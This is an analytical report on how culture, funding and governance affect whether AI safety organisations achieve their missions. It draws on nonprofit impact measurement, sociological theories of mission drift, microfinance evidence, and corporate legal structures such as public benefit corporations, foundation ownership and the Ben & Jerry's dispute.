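# How culture, funding and governance affect whether AI safety organisations achieve their missions

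## What are these organisations for, and how could anyone tell whether they succeed?

AI safety organisations are companies, research groups, campaigners and grantmakers that exist, by their own account, to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Like other mission-driven organisations, they give a public purpose rather than profit as their reason to exist, whatever their legal form. They worry about harms including cyberattacks, biological weapons and, at the extreme, AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction. In 2000 the field was little more than one small institute funded by private donations. By late 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

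Growth on that scale makes it harder for an organisation to keep to its mission. People disagree about whether these organisations have kept to theirs, and whether those that did have made anyone safer, partly because there is no agreed test for success.

### The kinds of organisation

Frontier developers build the most capable AI models of their time, and some have a safety mission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. The hope is that a careful developer at the front of the field can study the strongest models directly and set habits that its competitors copy.

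Research institutes work on ideas and methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* recounts that MIRI turned to countering the risks of such AI in 2005, after its staff realised that the AI might wipe out humanity. MIRI aimed to solve the problem of controlling such a system before anyone built one. Its vocabulary has spread more widely than its solutions, and researchers and officials still use terms it promoted, such as "alignment", the task of making an AI pursue what people want.

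Evaluators are outside bodies that test AI models or a developer's safeguards. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, where he had led safety work, to start the Alignment Research Center. An auditing group within it became METR, now one of the best-known evaluators. Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the findings, for instance if a developer delays a release or a government sets a rule.

Advocacy groups try to change law and public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which began its work on AI with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes four jobs these groups do: passing on expert opinion, researching policy, lobbying policymakers and campaigning in public. He argues that most try to do all four at once.

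Funders pay for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had granted $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The grants paid to train young researchers, keep existing institutes running and start new ones.

These kinds of organisation overlap. The Future of Life Institute also gives grants, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory and now runs a commercial company under a nonprofit's control. Christiano and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each led OpenAI's safety team at one time. So several organisations can usually share the credit or blame for an outcome.

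### From a paper to a reduced risk

People who evaluate charities distinguish between mission, outputs, outcomes and impact. The mission is an organisation's declared purpose. Outputs are what it produces, which ALNAP, a network concerned with evaluating humanitarian aid, defines as the products, goods and services that result from an intervention. Outcomes are the resulting changes in other people's behaviour or lives. The meaning of impact varies more. Many manuals use the word only for changes that take years and affect whole societies, while Ebrahim's *Measuring Social Change* uses it for the "difference made", whether short-term or long-term. Ebrahim's sense is more useful here, so impact means the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway.

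Suppose a research institute publishes a paper describing a test of whether an AI model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The paper is an output. If a frontier developer reads it, starts running the test before each release and holds back a model that fails, those actions are an outcome. The impact is how much the risk of a man-made epidemic falls, compared with a world in which the institute never wrote the paper. If the developer's own staff would have built an equivalent test a month later, the outcome looks just as good but the impact is close to zero.

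Ebrahim divides this chain at the output. An organisation controls most of what happens up to that point, much as a business does, but other people's decisions then determine whether the effect continues.

Some charities rely on existing research to link what they produce to the outcomes they want. In an article for Alliance magazine, Ebrahim described the Acumen Fund, which invests in companies that make anti-malarial bed nets. Acumen counts only the nets made and distributed, since research already links nets to less malaria. The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, combines several findings. It draws on studies in which a 10% rise in test scores is associated with a 4% rise in high school graduation, and graduation with about $6,500 more income a year. It treats these figures as placeholders until better research is available. Even these funders, whom Ebrahim chose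 as leaders in measurement, seldom measure impact directly. AI safety organisations are in a worse position than Acumen, because no literature links the number of papers, tests or briefings they produce to a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Four ways to fall short

An organisation drifts when its actions move gradually away from its stated purpose. Anthropic lists this among its business risks. According to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company tells investors that competition, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission and so damage its culture. Drift is different from an open change of purpose. Few would use the word for MIRI's turn from hastening powerful AI to guarding against it.

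An organisation can also stay faithful to its mission and still make no difference. A developer may keep strict safeguards while its rivals do not, and the danger then comes from the rivals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warns investors of this. Advocacy groups are more likely to make little difference because they duplicate one another. Leicht finds safety groups so alike in their views and methods that they act in unison, and one more similar group probably adds little.

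The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that did as much as MIRI to shape the field's ideas, closed in 2024. It can do no further good, although its ideas and former staff may. But stopping work can also serve an organisation's mission. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that provides much of the field's shared infrastructure, shut down one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme was doing good or harm, given the openings it had created for speeding up AI.

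The worst case, as Lightcone's worry suggests, is that an organisation brings about the opposite of what it intended. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind was the first company whose stated mission was to build what MIRI feared. Part of the safety community now mainly blames OpenAI and Anthropic for accelerating AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. Others reply that these companies care far more about the risks than a competitor such as Meta does. Advocacy can also backfire. Leicht argues that when some groups campaigned as hard as they could for SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI, and failed, most safety organisations suffered, including those that had not taken that risk.

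Outsiders can use public records to show that an organisation has closed, and often that it has drifted from its mission. To show that it had no effect, or did harm, they have to make a claim about what would have happened without it.

### Why success is hard to see

The harm that matters most to these organisations is rare or has not happened. In a hypothetical example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 90.4%. If safety work cut the yearly risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, that figure would rise to 91.4%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the work made a difference. Environmental groups can track carbon dioxide, water quality or the number of species, as Campos and Schiff point out, but human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Lesser harms can be observed. Anthropic says in its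 prospectus that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions. A count of such cases is some evidence of how well safeguards against misuse work, but much weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of a far more capable system.

The missing comparison makes a grant's effect hard to judge even when the amount and date are public. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics inside the safety community say the grant contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so hastened dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere, or a little earlier, so the grant hardly changed the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both sides accept that OpenAI received the grant and prospered, but they disagree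 about what would have happened without it, which no record can show.

Ordinary charities can also be corrected by the people they serve. Hanna (2010), in *The Hard Work of Measuring Social Impact*, describes how ActionAid, an international development charity, set up its measurements with the communities it works in so that they could tell it frankly how it was doing. AI safety organisations aim to serve everyone alive and, in many cases, people not yet born. Most of these people do not know that anyone is acting on their behalf, and they have no meeting where they can give feedback. Investors are better placed, since securities law obliges a company to warn them about risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for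 them. The filing does mention catastrophic risks to society, but it lists them among the reasons why the shares might lose value.

Most of the field's history comes from people who took part in it. Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He and Schiff cite the head of Lightcone as their source on Lightcone's decision, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, as their source for the defence of the OpenAI grant. Praise and blame therefore often come from people with a stake in the verdict, within a community that other critics have called a near-monoculture. This doesn't make the accounts false, and insiders know things that nobody else can.

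### What an organisation can reasonably measure

Alnoor Ebrahim and V. Kasturi Rangan faced a milder form of this problem when they studied nonprofits under pressure from funders to prove their results. In *What Impact?* (2014), they concluded that some organisations would do better to measure outputs or effects on individuals than long-term impact.

In Ebrahim's later wording, what an organisation should measure depends on how well anyone understands the link between cause and effect, and on how much control the organisation has over the result. A homeless shelter can count the beds and meals it provides. A vaccination programme can go further, because the effects of vaccines are well established. Two Indian charities that Ebrahim studied could track many of the later effects of their work, because in some villages they had been the only consistent providers of services for a generation.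 Groups that work on policy or human rights have neither a well-understood link between cause and effect nor much control over results. In the interview with Hanna, Ebrahim advises them to stop trying to prove their impact, and instead to set out how they expect to influence particular people, test that plan regularly and change it when it fails.

Most AI safety organisations resemble the policy groups, to varying degrees. A frontier developer largely controls its own models, so it can fairly answer for whether its safeguards held, but it has very little control over other developers' models. An evaluator can record whether a developer changed its plans after a test. An institute can find out whether engineers use its methods. If any of them claimed to have made humanity safer, it would be giving in to what Ebrahim calls overreach, the temptation to take credit for changes beyond one's control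 in order to win money and standing.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Impact Myths* raises the good objection that "impossible to measure" often means only impractical with the tools and budget at hand, and that the phrase gives donors and nonprofits an excuse while attention moves to whatever is easy to count. At a frontier developer, money is easy to count. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year before, but the company writes of its purpose, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". A manager who sees revenue figures every quarter but never a measure of progress towards the purpose will find it hard to give the two equal weight. The objection does not make impact measurable, but it does raise the standard for whatever is used instead. An organisation that cannot prove its impact can still write down in advance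 what it would expect to see if its plan were failing.

### Culture, funding and governance

Since nobody can observe impact directly, people who judge these organisations rely on indirect signs. Campos and Schiff list what a grantmaker would want to know about an AI company, including how much its employees care about risk, what its leaders truly intend and whether commercial motives will capture it. These internal matters correspond roughly to culture, funding and governance, which founders, donors and lawmakers can influence.

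Culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape what people in an organisation notice, say and do. Funding covers who pays, on what conditions, and how easily they could stop. Governance is the set of rules on who makes decisions, who can appoint or dismiss those people, and whom they answer to. These factors affect one another, so it is risky to attribute a result to any one of them. Leicht, for instance, argues that safety groups are alike because they rely on a few funders with similar ideas of what a good organisation looks like, and because the movement has a close-knit leadership and is prone to deference.

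A nonprofit may earn money and pay salaries, but it has no owners to receive its surplus. A share in a company normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic plans to give its founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Directors, the members of the board, owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care, which can limit what they can decide. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, gives the example of Twitter's sale to Musk. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong man to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations,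 whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The experts in the same story think Anthropic has kept wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

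## Why do organisations drift from their missions?

Between 1911 and 1978, sociologists studying political parties, government offices and public agencies described four ways in which organisations drift from their missions. Leaders can come to care most about keeping the organisation alive. Staff can treat following its rules as the goal. Allies it brings in for support can change what it does, and so can whoever supplies its money. None of this requires bad faith, so the people inside may not notice.

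Some of the best evidence on how often drift happens comes from microfinance, the lending of small sums to people too poor for ordinary banks. The largest comparison described below mostly did not find drift there, though many people had expected it.

### When survival becomes the goal

In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why socialist parties that demanded democracy for everyone had so little of it themselves. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had once belonged.

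His explanation starts with size. A thousand members can barely hold regular meetings and ten thousand can't, so the members appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win, and a negotiator had to carry a written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions picked delegates by rotation or by lot.

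As a party's work grows more complicated, it needs officials who can speak in public and understand the law, so it can no longer choose them by lottery. It starts to train and pay them instead. The German party had its own school for officials in Berlin from 1906. The officials soon know things that nobody else knows, which makes them hard to replace, and they can win arguments by threatening to leave. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with ordinary members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three.

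An undemocratic party could in principle still fight for its cause, but its full-time officials depend on it for their income and standing, and would lose both if a revolution failed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, this small elite came to treat the party as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. Michels expected even the most revolutionary parties to become conservative in this way. His admirers often cite the German party deputies' 1914 vote to finance the war, though the deputies had other motives too, including fear of Russia.

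Organisations do tend towards oligarchy, but one with a standing opposition can resist it. Michels overstated the tendency when he called it a law and wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He drew mainly on the parties and unions he knew, and he admitted that members could at least replace one set of leaders with another. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two internal parties had competed for office for decades.

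### When the rules become the goal

The American sociologist Robert Merton described how organisations can drift without anyone profiting from it. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, he argued roughly that a large organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them to follow rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake and stop asking what the rules are for. When a case comes up that the rule's writers never imagined, the staff apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

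His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went as a valued member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had a real attachment to the country, and few applicants could have shown a stronger one than Balchen.

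Merton added a different motive. Officials in a political party may protect their own jobs, but the official who refused Balchen gained only the knowledge that he had followed the rule, so replacing selfish staff with dedicated ones would not have helped. One anecdote can't show how common the problem is, and Merton didn't claim that it could.

### When allies change the goal

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gave up part of its mission in exchange for political safety. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. A federal agency with such wide powers could expect powerful local enemies, so the TVA worked through institutions that local people already trusted. It ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their network of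 advisers.

Selznick calls this cooptation, which means that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. The outsiders bring support but also their own aims. The agricultural colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. The colleges' allies inside the TVA steered its farm work towards established landowners and away from tenants and Black farmers. They helped reverse a policy of keeping broad strips of land around the new reservoirs publicly owned. They also set the TVA against other federal agencies that were trying to help the poorest farmers.

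The TVA's concessions did help it survive and carry out, with local support, the electricity programme its leaders cared about most. Whether that was drift or a sensible bargain depends on which part of the mission one thinks mattered. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, a talk that looked back after fifty years, Selznick (2000) still warned against letting cooptation compromise too many of an organisation's goals, which leaves room for compromising some of them.

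### When suppliers gain power

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the most general account in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs things from outside, such as money, staff, permits or equipment. Their theory, called resource dependence, is that whoever supplies something essential to an organisation gains power over it. They argued that a supplier has more power when the organisation needs the resource badly, when the supplier is free to decide who gets it and how it is used, and when there are few other suppliers. A charity with one large donor is therefore in a weaker position than one with a thousand small donors, even if both have the same budget.

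Salancik tested the idea on American defence contractors by studying their answers to an inquiry about their plans for employing women, at a time when the government was pressing its contractors on equal employment. Among the large and visible companies, those that relied more on sales to the government tended to give fuller answers. Dependence pulls an organisation towards what whoever supplies its resources wants, which can serve a public purpose, as it did here.

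Outside sources of money can also change who has power inside an organisation. In an earlier study of an American university, Salancik and Pfeffer found that the departments that brought in the most outside grants and contracts had the most influence over decisions, including how the university allocated its own money. Funders did not have to order this, because people deferred to the colleagues who brought in the money. In a company, those colleagues would usually be the ones with the best-selling product.

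An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes the growth of hybrid organisations, which pursue both a social purpose and commercial income, partly to founders who wanted to depend less on donations and subsidies. But hybrids also depend on customers and investors for money. According to the article, they typically drift by focusing on profits to the detriment of the social good.

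### Two Bolivian lenders

Commercial microfinance was one of the first fields in which researchers could study hybrid organisations closely. In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Battilana and Dorado compared two early Bolivian microfinance lenders, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Both grew out of nonprofits in the 1990s and became regulated lenders. They needed loan officers who could assess a street trader's ability to repay and who also cared whether the loan helped her. Few people had both qualities, because banking and development work had been separate careers.

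BancoSol hired experienced bankers and social workers. It stressed the mission in their training and hoped each group would become more like the other. Instead the two groups split. Each thought the other was damaging the bank, either by neglecting the poor or by neglecting repayment. The conflict disrupted lending, and many staff left.

Los Andes mostly hired new graduates with little or no work experience, who had no earlier professional loyalties. They learned as apprentices to senior staff. Los Andes focused their training on doing the work well, with accurate assessments and prompt repayment, and rewarded them by the same standard. It avoided that kind of split, and BancoSol later moved towards similar methods.

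Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid lasts only if its members share an identity that balances the two sides, and that hiring and early training are crucial to creating one. The detail is persuasive, but they compared only two organisations, which differed in more than hiring. Bolivian microfinance also went through a severe crisis in the late 1990s, which would have strained any lender. Oddly, the bank that talked more about its mission had the worse conflict, though people who agree on a purpose in general terms can still fight over individual loans. The approach at Los Andes carries a risk that Merton would have recognised, which is that staff who take pride in good procedure may be slow to notice if it stops helping the poor.

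### How common is drift?

A study of two lenders can show how drift might start, but not how often it does. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) examined the claim that microfinance lenders were leaving the poor for better-off customers, using data spanning 11 years from 379 lenders in 74 countries.

They mainly measured average loan size, but also checked whether lenders were switching from group to individual loans, from rural to urban customers, or away from women. Poor people generally borrow less, so a lender's average loan should rise if it moves to richer customers. Lenders have a commercial reason to do this, since a small loan takes almost as much staff time as a large one. If processing any loan costs $20 (a made-up figure), that is 10% of a $200 loan but only 2% of a $1,000 loan.

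Mersland and Strøm found no rise in average loan size across the industry as a whole, and no general shift towards individual loans or urban customers. In their regressions, however, higher average profit and higher average cost both tended to go with larger loans. So the commercial pull that critics described does seem to exist. The most likely reason it caused no general drift is that other things, above all lower costs, held it back. A lender that can process a loan for $10 instead of $20 has less reason to abandon the $200 borrower. This fits Mersland and Strøm's advice to pay more attention to cost efficiency.

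The result may not hold for all lenders, because every lender in the sample had been rated by an outside agency, and such lenders may be better run than the rest. The industry average can also stay flat while some lenders move upmarket and others move down. Drift can also happen without any change in loan size. The Mexican lender Compartamos kept its loans small, but when it sold shares to the public in 2007 its borrowers were paying about 100% a year in interest and tax, which critics called a betrayal of microfinance.

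The measure can also give a false alarm. Suppose a lender has 10,000 poor clients with loans of $200 each, and adds 2,000 shopkeepers with loans of $2,000 each. Its average loan rises from $200 to $500, although it still serves all its poor clients. If the profit from the shopkeepers pays for a new branch in a poor district, the lender serves more poor people than before.

### What a board can do

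In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair asked who should watch for mission drift. They divided hybrids by whether the paying customers are also the people the organisation exists to help. When they are, as with a microfinance bank's poor borrowers, the organisation is an "integrated hybrid". It has some protection against drift because it earns money only by serving those people, but it can still overcharge them or replace them with richer customers.

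In a "differentiated hybrid", the customers and the beneficiaries are different people. A bakery, for example, might sell bread to the public so that it can train and employ people who can't find other work. Its customers will complain if the bread is bad, but they may never find out that the training has got worse. The directors have to track the social results separately, because sales don't measure them.

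Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair put most of the responsibility on the board. The board has to check that the commercial work still serves the social purpose and answer to beneficiaries as well as investors, although beneficiaries rarely have formal power.

An AI developer with a safety mission looks like a differentiated hybrid. A business that buys a coding tool can tell whether the tool works, but it has little way of knowing whether the developer has made an AI catastrophe less likely, and others may be the ones who suffer if the developer hasn't.

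### Drift or a justified change?

Organisations ought to change when they learn something. The American charity behind the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and paid for the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine. Once the vaccine worked, the charity had a national network of volunteers and little need for them. In 1958 it turned to birth defects. This may have been a way to avoid closing, a sensible use of a rare asset, or both, since a change that suits the staff can also be right.

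A fair test is to imagine an adviser who cares only about the stated purpose and gains nothing if the organisation survives or grows. Would the adviser recommend the change? An outsider can get some way towards an answer with four questions:

1. What did the organisation say its purpose was, in words it wrote before the change?
2. What has it learned about the world that makes the new course serve this purpose better? A need for money counts only if the organisation can show what the money will do for the purpose.
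3. Has the same reasoning ever pointed towards something costly, such as turning down income or closing a programme, and did the leaders do it?
4. What result would show that the change was a mistake, and when would it be visible?

The lender with the shopkeepers can pass by saying that the larger loans will pay for a branch in a poor district, setting a target number of new poor clients, and going back to small loans if those clients don't appear. If it only says that growth makes it stronger, it fails the last question and probably the second. The March of Dimes does well on openness, but it was founded to fight polio, so its change is better described as a new mission than as a new strategy for the old one.

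The test can't settle every case. Leaders can write good reasons after the fact, and a young organisation may never have faced a choice that required a sacrifice. The test works best on a series of changes. A single change that brings in money proves little, but if ten in a row do, drift becomes the more likely explanation.

### What carries over to AI safety

Resource dependence applies most directly to AI safety organisations. Frontier developers need so much money and computing power that few suppliers can provide either. Small research institutes need far less, but often have very few potential donors. Cooptation is a risk wherever a safety organisation needs the cooperation of the people it hopes to restrain, as when an evaluator needs a developer's permission to test a model. Merton's problem could arise if a developer's staff complete every check their rules require on a model with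 new abilities that nobody anticipated when the rules were written.

The argument about political parties fits AI safety organisations less well, because most of them have no mass membership that could dismiss the leaders even in theory. Its point about staff depending on the organisation still applies, and that dependence may be stronger at a company that pays staff partly in shares than it was among party officials.

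The lesson from Bolivia is hard for frontier AI developers to apply. Los Andes could train a loan officer from scratch, but a frontier developer competes for experienced researchers and engineers who bring habits from other companies. It also grows much faster, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Apprenticeship requires enough experienced staff to teach the newcomers, and very fast growth makes such staff scarce.

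The largest difference is that a microfinance bank can count its poor clients, while an AI developer has no comparable measure of its mission. Mersland and Strøm used average loan size as a crude stand-in for that count, tested a popular accusation of drift against data from hundreds of lenders, and found it mostly wrong. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers to compare, and without such a measure, neither a developer nor its critics can show in this way whether it has drifted.

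AI developers also have an argument for growth that lenders lack. A developer that believes it must be at the front of the field to make AI safe can present almost any growth as progress towards its mission, whereas a lender that moves upmarket has to explain how richer customers help the poor. This makes it difficult to classify OpenAI's addition of a commercial company to its nonprofit, which its leaders justified by the cost of building advanced AI. The argument may be correct, but it makes the fourth question the most important one to ask. A developer could say in advance what its place at the front should achieve, for instance that two competitors will adopt a particular safeguard within a year, and what it will do if they don't.

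## Can a company's legal structure protect its mission?

Founders who fear that their company will drift from its mission can write the mission into its legal structure, which lets directors sometimes put it ahead of profit. They can also give control to people whom investors can't dismiss. Both methods protect directors who want to keep to the mission, but they do much less to restrain directors who don't, or to reduce the company's need for money and staff.

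### What Delaware asks of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and may benefit others only as a way of doing that. Judges rarely second-guess a careful decision by directors with no conflict of interest, so in practice directors can justify a good deal of generosity as good for business.

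Directors of a public benefit corporation have a broader duty under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's founding charter. The statute doesn't set weights for these, so directors could give profit nine-tenths of the weight. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a third and a fifth as other possible weights for profit.

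Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a hard test to fail. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the report's standards, and the company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require it.

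Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and those suing must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Listing therefore makes it far easier to sue the directors of a large company. At a private company worth $500 billion, shareholders would need a $10 billion stake. If the company listed at the same value, they would need only $2 million, which a modest charity could afford.

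Members of the public can't sue over the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. There is a practical case for this rule, because anyone alive could otherwise claim to be a victim of a bad decision by a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity. But it leaves enforcement of the mission to shareholders, who may lose money when the company pursues it.

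In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek the best price they can reasonably get when they sell control. Directors of an ordinary company do, which is why Twitter's board had so little freedom to refuse Elon Musk. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the ruling, which is the first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders when control changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender that ran short of cash in early 2025 and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the suit.

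This ruling partly answers the common criticism that the public benefit form is nearly redundant. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that scholars hold this view because ordinary directors already have so much discretion. These directors have the least discretion when selling control, and the public benefit form now clearly makes a difference in those sales. But the MPower shareholders complained only about the price, so the court didn't have to decide when a board has neglected its public benefit. Although the case is good evidence that the form protects directors, it provides no evidence that the form makes them pursue a mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, think a company can use its public benefit as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that duties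 and disclosure will do little to prevent this.

It is also easier to become a public benefit corporation than it once was. Delaware originally required holders of 90% of each class of shares to approve the conversion. The current subchapter drops that rule and requires no special vote to convert back. Unless its charter requires more, a public benefit corporation can usually become an ordinary company with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes.

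### Nonprofit parents and purpose trusts

Founders can go further and give control of the company to a body that doesn't exist to make money. If that body is a nonprofit, its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose and usually choose their own successors. Typically only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose, and donors to a Delaware nonprofit can't. An attorney general represents the public and gains nothing from the company's profits, but may have too few staff to watch every charity closely. This oversight can still matter, as when the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

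A trust can also hold the controlling shares. Trustees normally manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so its creator or a court has to name somebody to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust and holds special shares that elect part of the company's board. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can sue the trustees. Shareholders have a reason to sue if the trustees hold the business back, but little reason to sue if they let it take profitable risks with other people's safety.

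### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have long controlled companies in Denmark. A Danish founder may leave a foundation enough shares to control the company, and the foundation's board then elects most of the company's directors and chooses its own successors. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and later left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns only about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but its shares carry extra votes that give it a large voting majority.

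Companies owned by foundations generally perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's summary of the research. Most studies thus contradict standard theory, which predicts that these companies will do badly because no investor can replace a complacent board. The few studies of social performance suggest that they do at least as well on that measure. The economist Steen Thomsen and several co-authors found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

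Longer survival doesn't prove better management, because nobody can take over a foundation-owned company against the foundation's wishes, and founders tend to leave foundations businesses that are already successful. Design details also seem to matter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites work by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen which suggests that these companies do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still think of themselves as owners.

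The Danish evidence shows that a company can prosper without answering to its investors. We can learn much less from it about whether a foundation would give up profit for its mission, because Danish foundations seldom have to. Fried and Reiter point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research and other good causes. It needs dividends to fund these, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. The same is true of the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey and supports a school. By contrast, a foundation that exists to make AI safe might have to block its company's most profitable product.

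A frontier developer also needs far more outside money than the companies Danish foundations received, which could mostly grow from their own profits. Even those foundations have had to compromise when profits weren't enough. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter long required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule so that it could keep most of the votes with a much smaller share of the capital, and Carlsberg then sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. A frontier developer may need to raise money on that scale repeatedly before it makes a profit. Microsoft alone committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI. Extra votes let a foundation keep control when a company sells new shares, but investors can still decline to fund the next round.

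### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a better test of whether a legal structure can protect a mission that costs investors money. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, used the business to promote causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly half from its peak, and potential buyers had shown interest. Unilever, the consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and accepted unusual terms.

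Ben & Jerry's kept a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the independent directors filled the other nine. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

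In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location, so the local licensee, Avi Zinger, could hardly stop selling there while he sold in the rest of Israel. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but that it would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had included the statement about staying against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

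Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, including one from Zinger, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the settlements, including rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic but not in English.

The board sued Unilever days later, arguing that Unilever had given away a brand the board was supposed to protect. A judge refused to intervene immediately, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever's promises included $5 million for human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then fought over her choices. An arbitrator sided with Unilever in March 2024, and the board sued again in November, also accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Israel.

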